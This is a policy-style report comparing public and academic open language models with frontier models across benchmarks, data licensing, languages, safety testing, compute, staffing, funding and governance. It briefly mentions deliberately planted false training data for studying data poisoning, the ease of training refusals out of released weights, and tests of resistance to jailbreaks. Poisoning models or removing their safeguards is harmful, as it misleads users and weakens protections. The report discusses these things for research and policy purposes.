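OLMo performs about as well as company models of its size in mathematics and better in programming, so a fully open model need not be weak. It falls well short of them on graduate-level science. Apertus and EuroLLM do worse on every test except translation. Their science scores are close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

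Apertus 1.0 did much worse than Llama 3.3 despite using similar training compute, since both have 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The first Apertus report, *Apertus* (2025), gives scores from before and after post-training. On six tests of general language understanding, the Apertus base model averaged 67.5% and Meta's 67.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, Apertus scored 65.2% and Meta's model 75.9%. The Apertus base model had therefore learned language about as well as Meta's but had learned fewer facts. Weaker post-training then widened the MMLU gap from 11 points to 18. Unlike most other developers, the Apertus team had not yet used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

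A comparison with Marin shows the tradeoff in covering many languages. In the same report, Marin's 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the small Apertus on MMLU (65.5% to 60.9%) and school mathematics (80.6% to 62.9%), but lower on a version of MMLU in 15 languages (48.4% to 55.7%).

Scores also depend on who runs the test. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, Apertus 70B scored 75.2% when tested by its own developers and 61.2% when tested by EuroLLM's developers. The two groups marked answers differently, and each had an interest in its own model looking good, so differences of a few points between reports mean very little.

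#### Apertus 1.5 and its outside testers

The scores above are for the first version of Apertus. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 improves on nearly every test, and that the 8-billion-parameter model now follows instructions better than all the models they compared it with, including open-weight ones. An optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, adds up to 20 points in mathematics.

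Outsiders have found real but smaller gains. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes an August test in which the Zurich digital agency compared Apertus with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's current series. The test used ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the city. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports the agency's view that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. It still lags behind commercial models in whether the sources support every part of an answer, which Liip considers most important. Part of the problem was the surrounding software, which in one case gave the model an outdated source on Zurich's population. Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

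Artificialy, a company in Ticino, is more positive. It often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Since Artificialy sells services built on Apertus, its criticism probably deserves more weight than its praise.

### How many months behind

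To measure a lag, an evaluator takes a public model's score and looks for the first closed model that did as well on the same test:

lag = release date of the public model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

The table applies this to OLMo 3.1, released in December 2025, and the first Apertus, using scores that OpenAI and independent researchers published for the closed models.

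| Public model and test | Score | Closed model that had reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, MATH-500 | 85.7 | OpenAI's o1-mini (90.0), September 2024 | 15 months |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, HumanEval | 87.6 | GPT-4o (90.2), May 2024 | 19 months |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, MMLU-Pro | 66.5 | Claude 3 Opus (68.5), March 2024 | 21 months |
| Apertus 1.0 70B, MMLU | 69.6 | GPT-3.5 (70.0), November 2022 | 34 months |

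Public and academic models lag the leading firms' models by one to three years at release, depending on the model and the subject. Swissinfo reports that Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy independently estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models. His estimate falls within that range, though it is only one engineer's judgement.

The figures are rough because different groups ran the tests with different instructions, and o1-mini reasoned before answering while OLMo did not. Training data may also include some of the test questions, which would make a later model look better than it is. The Apertus team found and removed hundreds of translated test problems from its candidate data. Evaluators can reduce these errors by combining many tests into one index, so that no single test determines the result.

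The choice of tests probably makes the lag look shorter than it is. All four tests use short questions with known answers, and the best closed models have since progressed to long tasks that involve using other software. Public models are weakest at such tasks, if Artificialy's experience is typical.

Training compute gives a longer lag. If frontier compute has grown fivefold a year, a gap of 180 times corresponds to:

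ln(180) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 3.2 years

For Prelude, with a gap of about 2,400 times, the answer is 4.8 years. Public models do better than that on many tests because their developers can use methods and data that did not exist when the frontier firms were at the same scale.

Open-weight models from companies are much closer to the frontier. GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind on cyber skills, though it is also far bigger than any model in the public group. At equal size, the gap between company and public models is smaller but still clear. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, released in April 2025, scored higher on general knowledge than OLMo 3.1 did eight months later. A public body that only wants the most capable model it can download should therefore choose a company's.

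### What public models do better

#### Rights to the training data

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors what they may copy. The Apertus team applied these instructions retroactively, so if a site opted out of AI training in 2025, the team also removed pages that others had collected from it years before. It excluded material with restrictive licences and removed personal information.

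These rules can reduce a model's performance, and the team measured part of the effect. It fine-tuned copies of a partly trained 8-billion-parameter Apertus on the same collection of instructions, with and without the examples whose licences it considered too restrictive. Filtering lowered the average over 13 tests from 44.3% to 41.7%. Most of that drop came from one form of the MMLU test, on which the score halved to 25.3%, no better than chance. Fine-tuning adds few facts, so the low score more likely reflects answers in the wrong format than lost knowledge. The filtered version did better on a test of truthfulness.

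Models trained only on permissively licensed text may not always lag behind. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that models trained on MixtureVitae, a dataset of such text, matched or beat models trained on two popular datasets without the same licensing limits, and did particularly well on mathematics and code. OpenEuroLLM helped to make MixtureVitae, so independent tests would be more convincing.

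Apertus also avoids repeating its training text word for word, a common complaint in copyright cases. During training, the team excluded about 2% of tokens from the learning signal, which makes it harder for the model to recite a whole passage. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.18, practically the same as for books that were not in the training data. The model sometimes fell into repetitive loops, which could have hidden memorization, so the team repeated the test with a more varied way of choosing words, and the result held.

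Open data may include work that its authors did not agree to share. Prelude's published list of sources includes several large collections of web pages. Authors can use the list to check whether their pages are included, which they cannot do with a closed model, but publishing the list is not the same as getting their permission.

#### Smaller languages

Swissinfo cites estimates that about 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with about 10% for typical models. The best evidence that this helps comes from Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The Apertus team compared its 70-billion-parameter model with Llama 3.3 using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 when translating standard written Romansh into German. Both models scored much lower when translating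 into Romansh. Apertus scored 15.2 and Llama 11.9 when translating into Sursilvan, a regional variety.

EuroLLM is also strongest at translation. EuroLLM-22B matches Gemma 3 27B and beats Qwen 3 32B across the EU's official languages, and even the 9-billion-parameter version scores 83.6 on the same test. But on academic knowledge questions in those languages, EuroLLM-22B scores 46.8%, compared with 61.6% for Gemma and 71.3% for Qwen. Public developers have trained their models to write languages like Estonian and Maltese well, but haven't given them more knowledge in those languages than company models have.

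Even on questions about its own country, a locally built model does not always score highest. The Apertus team wrote a test about Switzerland in five languages. Its own 70-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, the best result among fully open models, but Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 74.3%. Llama probably learned its facts about Switzerland as part of a much larger body of general knowledge.

Prelude is less multilingual than its purpose suggests. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its training data, leaving 2 trillion tokens for about 35 other languages, an average of less than 60 billion each. The smallest languages get far less. The consortium still reports that, on multilingual tests, Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models it compared.

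#### A record that others can inspect

Unlike frontier firms, these projects publish versions of their models from partway through training as well as the finished ones. The OpenEuroLLM team saved a copy of Prelude about every 20 billion tokens, nearly 500 in all, and released intermediate versions with its logs. A researcher can compare successive versions to find out when the model learned Finnish grammar, or whether a change in the data made it worse. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-5.6. The record is incomplete for now because the consortium is still preparing to release the data from the last phase of training.

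The Apertus team planted a small amount of false data in its training set. Scientists can use this false data to study data poisoning, in which an attacker posts text online to change how future models behave. Such experiments require a full-size model whose training data are known exactly.

Other developers have chosen Apertus for the same reason. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team used it for a version of SEA-LION because researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data went into a model. EPFL scientists used it in MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models.

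Publishing the data doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the Swiss model's summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary got full marks for public datasets but almost none for data collected from the web, because the team said it had used crawlers without giving details. These grades apply to the public summary, not the datasets, which outsiders have judged more favorably. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found the data documentation for the first Apertus thorough.

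### Who uses them

Swissinfo reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. That is about 330,000 a month for all versions, compared with 6 million a month for a single Llama model in early 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download the same model every time it restarts a server, while another may download it once and serve thousands of people.

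Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions of the model. The true numbers are probably higher, since users don't have to report to him. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages and can't send them to a foreign company. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs the model on its own computers to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament and compare what politicians said with what they later did, according to CSCS (2026).

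These jobs are useful, though on a far smaller scale than ChatGPT's. In each case, the user had sensitive documents, an unusual language or a need to know what was in the model, and could accept weaker general performance. People who just want a good assistant have less reason to switch. Some early users called the first Apertus unusable within weeks of its launch. Its developers answer that they never meant to compete with ChatGPT and that Apertus is a foundation for others to build on.

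Public AI announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that version 1.5 was available on its inference service on the day of release, and CSCS set up a separate service for Swiss academics.

### Safety

In its announcement of *Prelude 9B*, the OpenEuroLLM consortium says the model has had no safety training and has no refusal behaviour, and warns against using it as a chatbot in this form. Researchers need base models to study what later training changes, but the warning is this model's only safeguard against careless use.

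Refusals would offer limited protection because anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away at little cost. A public developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model also can't recall the weights it has released. It can only publish a better version and ask people to use it, whereas a frontier firm can change a closed model for every user.

The Apertus team has tried to make that request more effective. People who download version 1.5 must agree to an acceptable use policy and give an email address so the team can contact them about updates. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* model card advises replacing the weights every six months, partly for data protection. If someone asks the team to delete personal information, the team changes its training data filters, but the correction reaches users only with the next release. Even then it may be incomplete, because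 a new version trained from old weights can retain some of what they had learned.

The projects differ widely in how much safety work they report.

| Project | Reported safety work |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Standard tests of bias, toxicity, hazardous knowledge and resistance to manipulation; manual checks before release |
| Prelude 9B | None yet; the developers warn against deployment |
| EuroLLM-22B | No safety test among the main results |
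| OLMo | Tests of harmful requests and attempts to get around refusals |
| Marin 8B | Developers state that it had no safety tuning or evaluation |
| SEA-LION, version 4 | Developers tell users to carry out their own safety training |

Apertus has the most extensive testing programme of the European projects. Xu and colleagues list manual checks on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, sexual abuse, disinformation and harmful health advice. Frontier firms do similar testing with larger teams and also let government institutes examine some models before release.

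The Apertus team also wrote a charter of the values it wanted the model to follow. Its 11 articles cover subjects such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control. For the first version of Apertus, the team used Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate possible answers from 1 to 9 against the Swiss charter. It then trained Apertus towards the answers with the highest ratings. In version 1.5, only the smaller model went through a separate stage of charter training.

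The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents to find out whether the public shared these values. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. The sample was small and came from an online panel and a university laboratory. Few people would object to principles this general. Still, the survey is a form of public consultation. Anyone can also read the charter, and people who disagree with it can train their own version of the model on a different one.

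The immediate danger from these models is modest because stronger open-weight models are already available. A criminal has little reason to choose Prelude over Qwen or GLM. This holds only while public models remain weaker. If a shock gave their developers enough computing power and staff to approach the frontier, they would have to decide whether to keep releasing weights, which can't be withdrawn, and would need a much larger safety team before releasing more.

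## Whether public projects could use more people, computing power and money

Public models are one to three years behind those of the frontier firms. A shock to those firms might suddenly make chips, researchers or grants available to public developers. The capacity premise is that these developers could use them. Whether they could depends on their scarcest resource. A team gains little from new chips if nobody can run them, or from excellent researchers if they have to wait for computer time.

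### Computing power

Most public developers don't own the machines they train on. They apply for time on a supercomputer that a government or university runs for many kinds of science. An application typically describes the project, shows that the software runs well on that machine and asks for a number of GPU-hours. Reviewers compare it with rival applications, and a successful group gets an allowance to use by a fixed date, often within a year. Its jobs then wait in a queue with everyone else's. Many centres stop any job after a day or two, so a long training run has to save its progress and rejoin the queue.

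A developer with its own cluster can start when it likes and keep one run going for months, but it pays for the chips even when they are idle:

cost per useful hour = yearly cost of a chip ÷ hours of use in the year

Suppose, for illustration, that owning a chip costs $14,000 a year, including its share of the building, electricity and staff. Each hour of use then costs about $1.80 if the chip is busy 90% of the time, and $4 if it is busy 40% of the time. Owning the chip is cheaper than renting one at $2 an hour only if the developer keeps it busy at least 80% of the time. A small laboratory that trains one model a year may not manage that, which is a good reason to share a machine. But a team on a shared machine can't quickly get more computing time, because the other scientists keep the time allocated to them until the next round of applications.

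The consortium behind Prelude has a large allowance of this kind. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on the European supercomputers LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5. That is enough to run about 1,140 chips continuously for a year, and would cost about $20 million at $2 per GPU-hour. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could supply as many GPU-hours in less than six hours.

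The amount of computing done in a GPU-hour depends on the machine. Leonardo's chips belong to the generation before the H100 and have about a third of its peak speed. At a quarter of peak speed, training Prelude would take about 600,000 GPU-hours on H100s but nearly 2 million on Leonardo. LUMI has AMD chips, so engineers must adapt software written for Nvidia chips. The consortium also cannot easily join the four machines for one large run, because the chips have to exchange results every few seconds and the links between countries are too slow.

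The consortium could probably use more computing time immediately. Its next model has 32 billion parameters. If the consortium trains it on 10 trillion tokens, as it did Prelude, the final run will take about 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. If final runs took the same share of computing as at Z.ai and MiniMax, they would use between 1.2 million and 2.3 million of the grant's 10 million hours, so the grant is barely enough for one such model and the experiments needed to develop it.

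A much larger gift of chips would be harder to use. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers need software that detects each fault and restarts training from a recently saved copy of the model. The Apertus team has trained on about 4,000 chips at once, so it could probably manage a machine a few times larger. Most public teams have less experience.

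#### The US research resource

In the United States, academics can apply for computing time through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines public machines with resources from companies. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far.

In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with a centre in Texas, will receive $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Its staff will build a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing time. The award pays for this work, not for a large new machine. NSF took a year to announce the winner after inviting proposals on 2 September 2025 in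 *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

New hardware may come from a separate NSF programme. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes an initial ten regional hubs. An even split would give each hub $10 million. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including installation, that would buy 250 chips and leave nothing for staff. A hub with 250 H100s would need more than three and a half years to train Apertus 70B. The American system can therefore support hundreds of small projects, but a group that wanted to build a large public model would have to find computing power elsewhere or persuade the foundation to concentrate its resources.

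#### California's university data centres

Colleges in California can own chips without each hiring specialists to run them. *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026) describes a shared network called CENIC AIR. Each college buys its own hardware, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) and CENIC, which runs the colleges' data network, operate it for them. Only 14 of the state's more than 400 degree-granting institutions are research-intensive universities that might be able to afford their own team.

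In March 2026 the network had 1,044 GPUs on more than 20 campuses. That is nearly as many as OpenEuroLLM's grant would keep running for a year, but the average campus has only about 50. GPUs so far apart can't easily be used together to train one large model. They are more useful for teaching, small experiments and running finished models.

The state's community colleges want to add to this network. California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request* asks for a one-time $9 million to buy chips designed for inference and $12 million a year to operate them for all 116 colleges. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). California State University is in early talks with both. The community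 colleges' plan would move users to publicly owned machines, but someone else would still have to develop the models.

Universities could also lend one another idle computing time. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) recommends that public agencies fund such projects and that each institution be free to put its own researchers first. He runs an initiative that works on this technology. He also recommends federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model on their own patients' records and share only the resulting changes to its weights. The records stay at each hospital, although an attacker can sometimes recover details from the changes. Public institutions could use this method to train on data that no frontier firm can buy. It suits a specialised medical model better than a general assistant.

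### People

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes OLMo, pays well by academic standards. Its job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers a postdoctoral researcher $159,650 a year, far more than most universities pay at that level. Another advertisement, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, offers base pay of $166,000 to $250,000, plus bonuses, for a non-research job.

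Frontier firms pay much of their staff's income in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A public laboratory with $10 million to spend on pay could hire about 60 people at Ai2's postdoctoral salary, or six at that average.

The difference in pay depends on the firm's share price, so only some shocks would narrow it. Anthropic's valuation rose despite the Pentagon dispute and the export order, so its researchers had no financial reason to leave. After a collapse, a secure job at $160,000 would look much better. A firm's success might also allow a few people to leave, since some of Anthropic's staff will be rich enough to work wherever they like once they are free to sell their shares.

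Frontier firms attract researchers with computing power as well as pay. OpenAI's research and training used half of its computing power, which would have been around 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if the company had 5,000 employees, that would be more than 170 chips for each of them. OpenEuroLLM's grant works out at 57 chips for each of its 20 partner organisations. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to OpenEuroLLM would have to give up most large experiments. A public laboratory that wanted to hire from frontier firms would therefore need to offer computing time along with the job.

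Teams at public laboratories are also small. OpenAI has grown to several thousand employees, while Ai2 says in a job advertisement for a partnerships role that it "runs lean". In a small group, a single departure can hold up a project. Ai2 lost its chief executive in 2026 but has kept publishing. Its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters on 1 December.

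So far the year's conflicts have brought public projects little visible help. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar was one of several prominent people to leave OpenAI within weeks, as concerns about safety grew. But there is no well-documented case of a research team leaving a frontier firm for a public model project after the Pentagon dispute or the export order. Individuals may have moved unnoticed, and it is too early to know who will still be in public work after two years.

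### Money

Current AI, a nonprofit launched at a Paris summit in early 2025, wants to build a free "public option" for AI. Its backers have committed more than $400 million, including €100 million from the French government, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind are also contributing, so a frontier firm is helping to pay for a public alternative to its own products. Current AI says its backers expect no financial return.

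OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. The table shows how long each public or nonprofit budget would last at that rate.

| Budget | Amount | Time in which OpenAI would spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI's commitments | $400 million | 3 days |
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | 18 hours |
| NSF's data systems for AI-driven science | $83 million | 15 hours |
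| NSF's grant for Ai2's open models | $75 million | 13 hours |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 6 hours |
| California community colleges' request, first year | $21 million | 4 hours |

NSF announced the $83 million for data systems in a separate round of awards. Several of the budgets cover more than one year, so the gap in annual spending is wider than it appears in the table.

Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. On that budget, it would have to rely heavily on published research or start from other developers' model weights.

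Current AI would also have to spend much faster. Its first grants totalled $3.2 million, shared among four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. At that average of $800,000, it would need to make 625 grants a year to spend $500 million. Larger grants would reduce that number, but few organisations outside the frontier firms could use $50 million well. The small first round doesn't prove that Current AI is slow, since starting carefully may avoid waste and commitments can take years to turn into cash.

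Restrictions on how developers can use public money make it even harder to absorb. OpenEuroLLM can't pay salaries with GPU-hours, and a grant for buying chips won't cover the electricity to run them. The community colleges' plan would cost $69 million over five years, but only $9 million of that (13%) would go on chips. Most of the rest would go on hosting, power, maintenance, engineers and training. Public institutions that received a bankrupt AI firm's chips for free would still have to fund most of the cost of using them.

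Money is the most flexible of the three resources. A team that already works well can rent extra chips within weeks, while recruiting experienced engineers may take most of a year. Public developers could therefore quickly use a modest increase in funding, perhaps a doubling of their budgets. They could use a tenfold increase only if the funding lasted long enough for them to hire people and build an organisation that could use it.

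### From a released model to a working service

To use a released model, a school needs chips, software that shares them among many users, a website or app, and people to fix faults and answer complaints. In UC San Diego's description of TritonGPT, the university's own assistant, a user signs in with a campus account and sees only a chat window. A gateway sends the user's request to an approved model and, where necessary, adds the user's files, campus documents or results from other software.

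UC San Diego's *TritonGPT* page says the service runs in the university's supercomputer centre and is free for campus employees. The university controls the data and pays for the computing, but it built TritonGPT with Meta's Llama, so it still depends on a company for the model.

Current AI and about nine other organisations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, assembled an open-source chatbot called Alpha Chat in seven weeks. Running a chatbot for years is harder, because someone has to pay for every answer.

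As a rough estimate, $9 million would buy the community colleges 225 chips at $40,000 each, or one for about every 10,000 of their 2.2 million students. If each student asked two questions a day and got 500-token answers, each chip would need to produce 10 million tokens a day, an average of 116 a second. A modern chip running a medium-sized model can produce over a thousand tokens a second when it serves many people at once, so the plan looks feasible for ordinary questions, even at busy times. It would not support heavy use of AI agents, because one programming task that used 500,000 tokens would take as much capacity as 1,000 of those answers.

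#### Competing with OpenAI's prices

The colleges expect to pay a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". That was easy to believe at the price in the University of California's previous contract with OpenAI, which was at least $10 per user per month, according to inewsource. At that price, covering 2.2 million students would cost $264 million a year, compared with $12 million to run the colleges' own system.

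Then OpenAI offered the university a much better deal. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports a $1.2 million agreement, announced in November, that covers all students and faculty. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) describes this as the annual cost. The university has roughly 300,000 students, so it would pay about $4 per student a year, or less per person if faculty are counted. The community colleges would pay about $5.50 per student in running costs, plus the price of the chips.

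The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the colleges could use their system for tutoring tools and other software as well as chat, and the university had not finalised the purchasing terms when it announced its deal. Still, the public service looks expensive compared with this contract, though it looked cheap compared with last year's. OpenAI can sell below cost while investors cover its losses, which a public college can't do. A financial shock could remove that advantage. If OpenAI had to raise its prices to survive, the colleges' plan would again be far cheaper, provided they had already built the system.

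Some colleges may prefer their own system even at a higher price. Whalen (2026), in *Why are California universities building data centers?*, quotes an adviser to the community colleges who worries that student data will "leak" despite contracts that forbid OpenAI from training on it. If the colleges ran the model themselves, they would control the data from start to finish.

#### The Public AI Inference Utility

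People without a university account can use the nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility, which offers Apertus and other public models in one place and sends users' requests to computers that its partners provide. This lets developers such as the Swiss team concentrate on training, and lets small organisations try Apertus without buying chips.

Public AI lists national computing centres in Switzerland and Australia among its partners, along with Amazon Web Services and two smaller cloud companies. It also asks volunteer programmers to help build the service. The partners have no obvious reason to pay for unlimited growth. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic, so it might not want to subsidise a service that took customers from Claude.

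A government could prepare for a sudden rise in demand by agreeing to pay for a minimum amount of inference each year and for extra capacity in an emergency. The utility could then sign contracts with several hosts before a crisis. In most years, taxpayers would pay for some reserved capacity that went unused.

### Who should organise the work

#### A company modelled on Airbus

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan and colleagues blame the weakness of national laboratories on bureaucracy, legal caution and duplicated work, but they think middle-sized countries together have enough talent and money to compete. Private companies such as Mistral move faster than the laboratories but have little reason to pool their work with rivals.

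Tan and colleagues propose a single company in which each country would choose one member, either a public laboratory or a private firm. The members would share the cost of pretraining and sell access through one API. Each would then adapt the model to its own country's languages and run it in local data centres. Governments could support the company by committing in advance to buy its services. To prevent countries from dividing the work according to national pride, Tan and colleagues would avoid permanent quotas and plan an orderly shutdown in case the company failed.

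They advise starting with four laboratories instead of twenty. Some evidence supports this. OpenEuroLLM, with 20 partners, started in February 2025 and took 22 months to publish its first base model, while three Swiss institutions had released two versions of Apertus by July 2026. However, the Swiss team had a powerful new machine at one of its own institutions, and OpenEuroLLM didn't receive its large grant until December 2025. Access to computing may explain as much of the difference as the number of partners does.

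Tan and colleagues estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months, using existing open models and about 100,000 GPU-hours costing $150,000. The $150,000 covers only computing. Paying the team at Ai2's postdoctoral rate would add about $400,000. The total of about $550,000 is still cheap for a trial, though a successful trial would be little evidence of whether the company could train a competitive model of its own.

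The comparison with aircraft has limits, some of which Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Airlines were few in number, and governments owned or influenced many of them, so states could help Airbus find its first customers. An AI company has to win over millions of people and businesses. Airbus also took decades to overtake Boeing. European governments set it up in 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Even if an AI company took only a fifth as long, the market would have changed completely by then.

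Some of what Tan and colleagues count as excessive legal caution is the reason people choose public models. Apertus's developers removed text whose owners had opted out of AI training, and a company under pressure to match ChatGPT might stop doing that. It could also end up answering mainly to shareholders rather than to the public if Mistral and other private members expected a return on their investment.

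#### A laboratory modelled on CERN

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, which European governments founded in 1954 because none of them could easily afford its machines alone. Member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and visiting scientists from universities do much of the research. An AI version would put a large computing cluster and a permanent staff in one organisation, which would publish its results.

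A permanent public organisation with its own computing power would remove several of the obstacles that public developers face now. Researchers would no longer have to split a project among four different types of machine or reapply for time every year. The organisation could keep experienced engineers between projects, and offer people leaving a frontier firm both a job and the computing power to make it worthwhile. The European Future AI Initiative comes closest to this model, although companies are supplying much of its money.

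Tan and colleagues object that research consortia, which they say include the CERN proposals, have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. This criticism is fair if the aim is to replace ChatGPT, but it matters much less if the aim is to discover new methods or train a model that others can build on, since CERN has never needed customers. Tan and colleagues also praise CERN's transparent governance for sustaining political and financial support.

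Speed is a greater concern. CERN's members approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in 1994, and it started up in 2008. Nobody else was building a comparable collider, and physicists expect to use the LHC for decades. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a CERN for AI would have to replace most of its equipment several times in 14 years. Its members would have to keep paying for this long after the shock that persuaded them to join.

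#### A consortium of companies

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on OLMo, argues for a consortium of companies to fund open models jointly. Many companies build products on open weights and would suffer if Meta or Alibaba stopped releasing them. They also have engineers, computing power and customers, which public laboratories lack. A consortium could therefore start faster than an organisation that needs a treaty or a new law.

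A consortium of companies funding an open model would have to overcome the usual problem with public goods, which is that companies can benefit without paying. Suppose the model costs $500 million a year to develop and is worth $40 million a year to each of 20 companies. If all of them join, each pays $25 million and gains $15 million. But a company that stays out can download the same weights and keep the full $40 million. If eight companies leave, the remaining 12 have to pay nearly $42 million each, more than the model is worth to them, and the consortium collapses.

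Despite this, companies sometimes pay for shared software, as many have done for Linux. Members gain influence over the project and employ people who understand it well. An AI consortium could also give its members early access to new models, though everyone else would have to wait. A government could join as a funder and insist on prompt release, or on support for languages that no company would pay for. Without a government or another public body among its decision-makers, the consortium would be at most differently governed, not public, because member companies would choose what to build even though the models would be open to everyone.

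The consortium would also be vulnerable to a general crash, the kind of shock that might make it most useful. A member short of cash could stop paying for the shared model long before it cut its own products, and several members might do so in the same month.

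## Whether public developers would rely less on scale

With extra chips, staff or money, public developers could do more of what they do now, which is mostly to train language models by the established method on a small budget. But the path premise requires them to develop AI differently. They would have more reason to do so if useful AI needed far less computing power than the frontier firms use, because they would then lose little quality by using a less compute-intensive method.

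### The argument that cheap models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that money buys only a temporary lead. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" one that always spends the same small sum, $1,000 in their example. Both follow a simplified scaling law:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, L₀ is the part of it that no training can remove, A is a constant, and the exponent α is 0.155. C is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Each year, cheaper hardware gives every developer 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as useful. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year without extra spending. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much each year,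 so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

The table applies these growth rates from the year when both developers spend the same amount. It sets the error that training can remove at 100 in that year.

| Years later | Error left, fixed budget | Error left, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

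The gap is widest after about three years:

ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

After that it shrinks, because the leader has little error left to remove. The timing of the peak depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, it comes after about ten years.

On the same assumptions, however, the fixed-budget model falls nearly six months further behind the leader each year. In year 10 it is only as good as the leader's model was in year 5. The gap in error still closes because the leader's later improvements are small, so the argument depends on whether small improvements matter.

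#### Tasks with and without a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two colleagues, qualifies the argument. It proves that under this kind of growth the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap may last forever or keep growing. For measures that grow smoothly, it closes only if performance rises more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. At that rate, a developer would have to square its compute for each fixed gain in performance.

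The figures for year 10 can support both conclusions. Suppose the remaining error is the chance of a mistake at each step of a task, which is 12.0% for the cheap model and 1.7% for the expensive one. The difference of about 10 percentage points may hardly matter to someone who checks every answer. But the cheap model makes about seven times as many mistakes, so if a single mistake ruins a job, the expensive model can complete jobs about seven times as long with the same chance of success. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

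Many uses of public models require only a certain level of capability. Once a cheap model can translate a Ticino permit application correctly, a better one adds little. But finding software flaws before an attacker does requires a model that keeps improving, because the attacker's model improves too.

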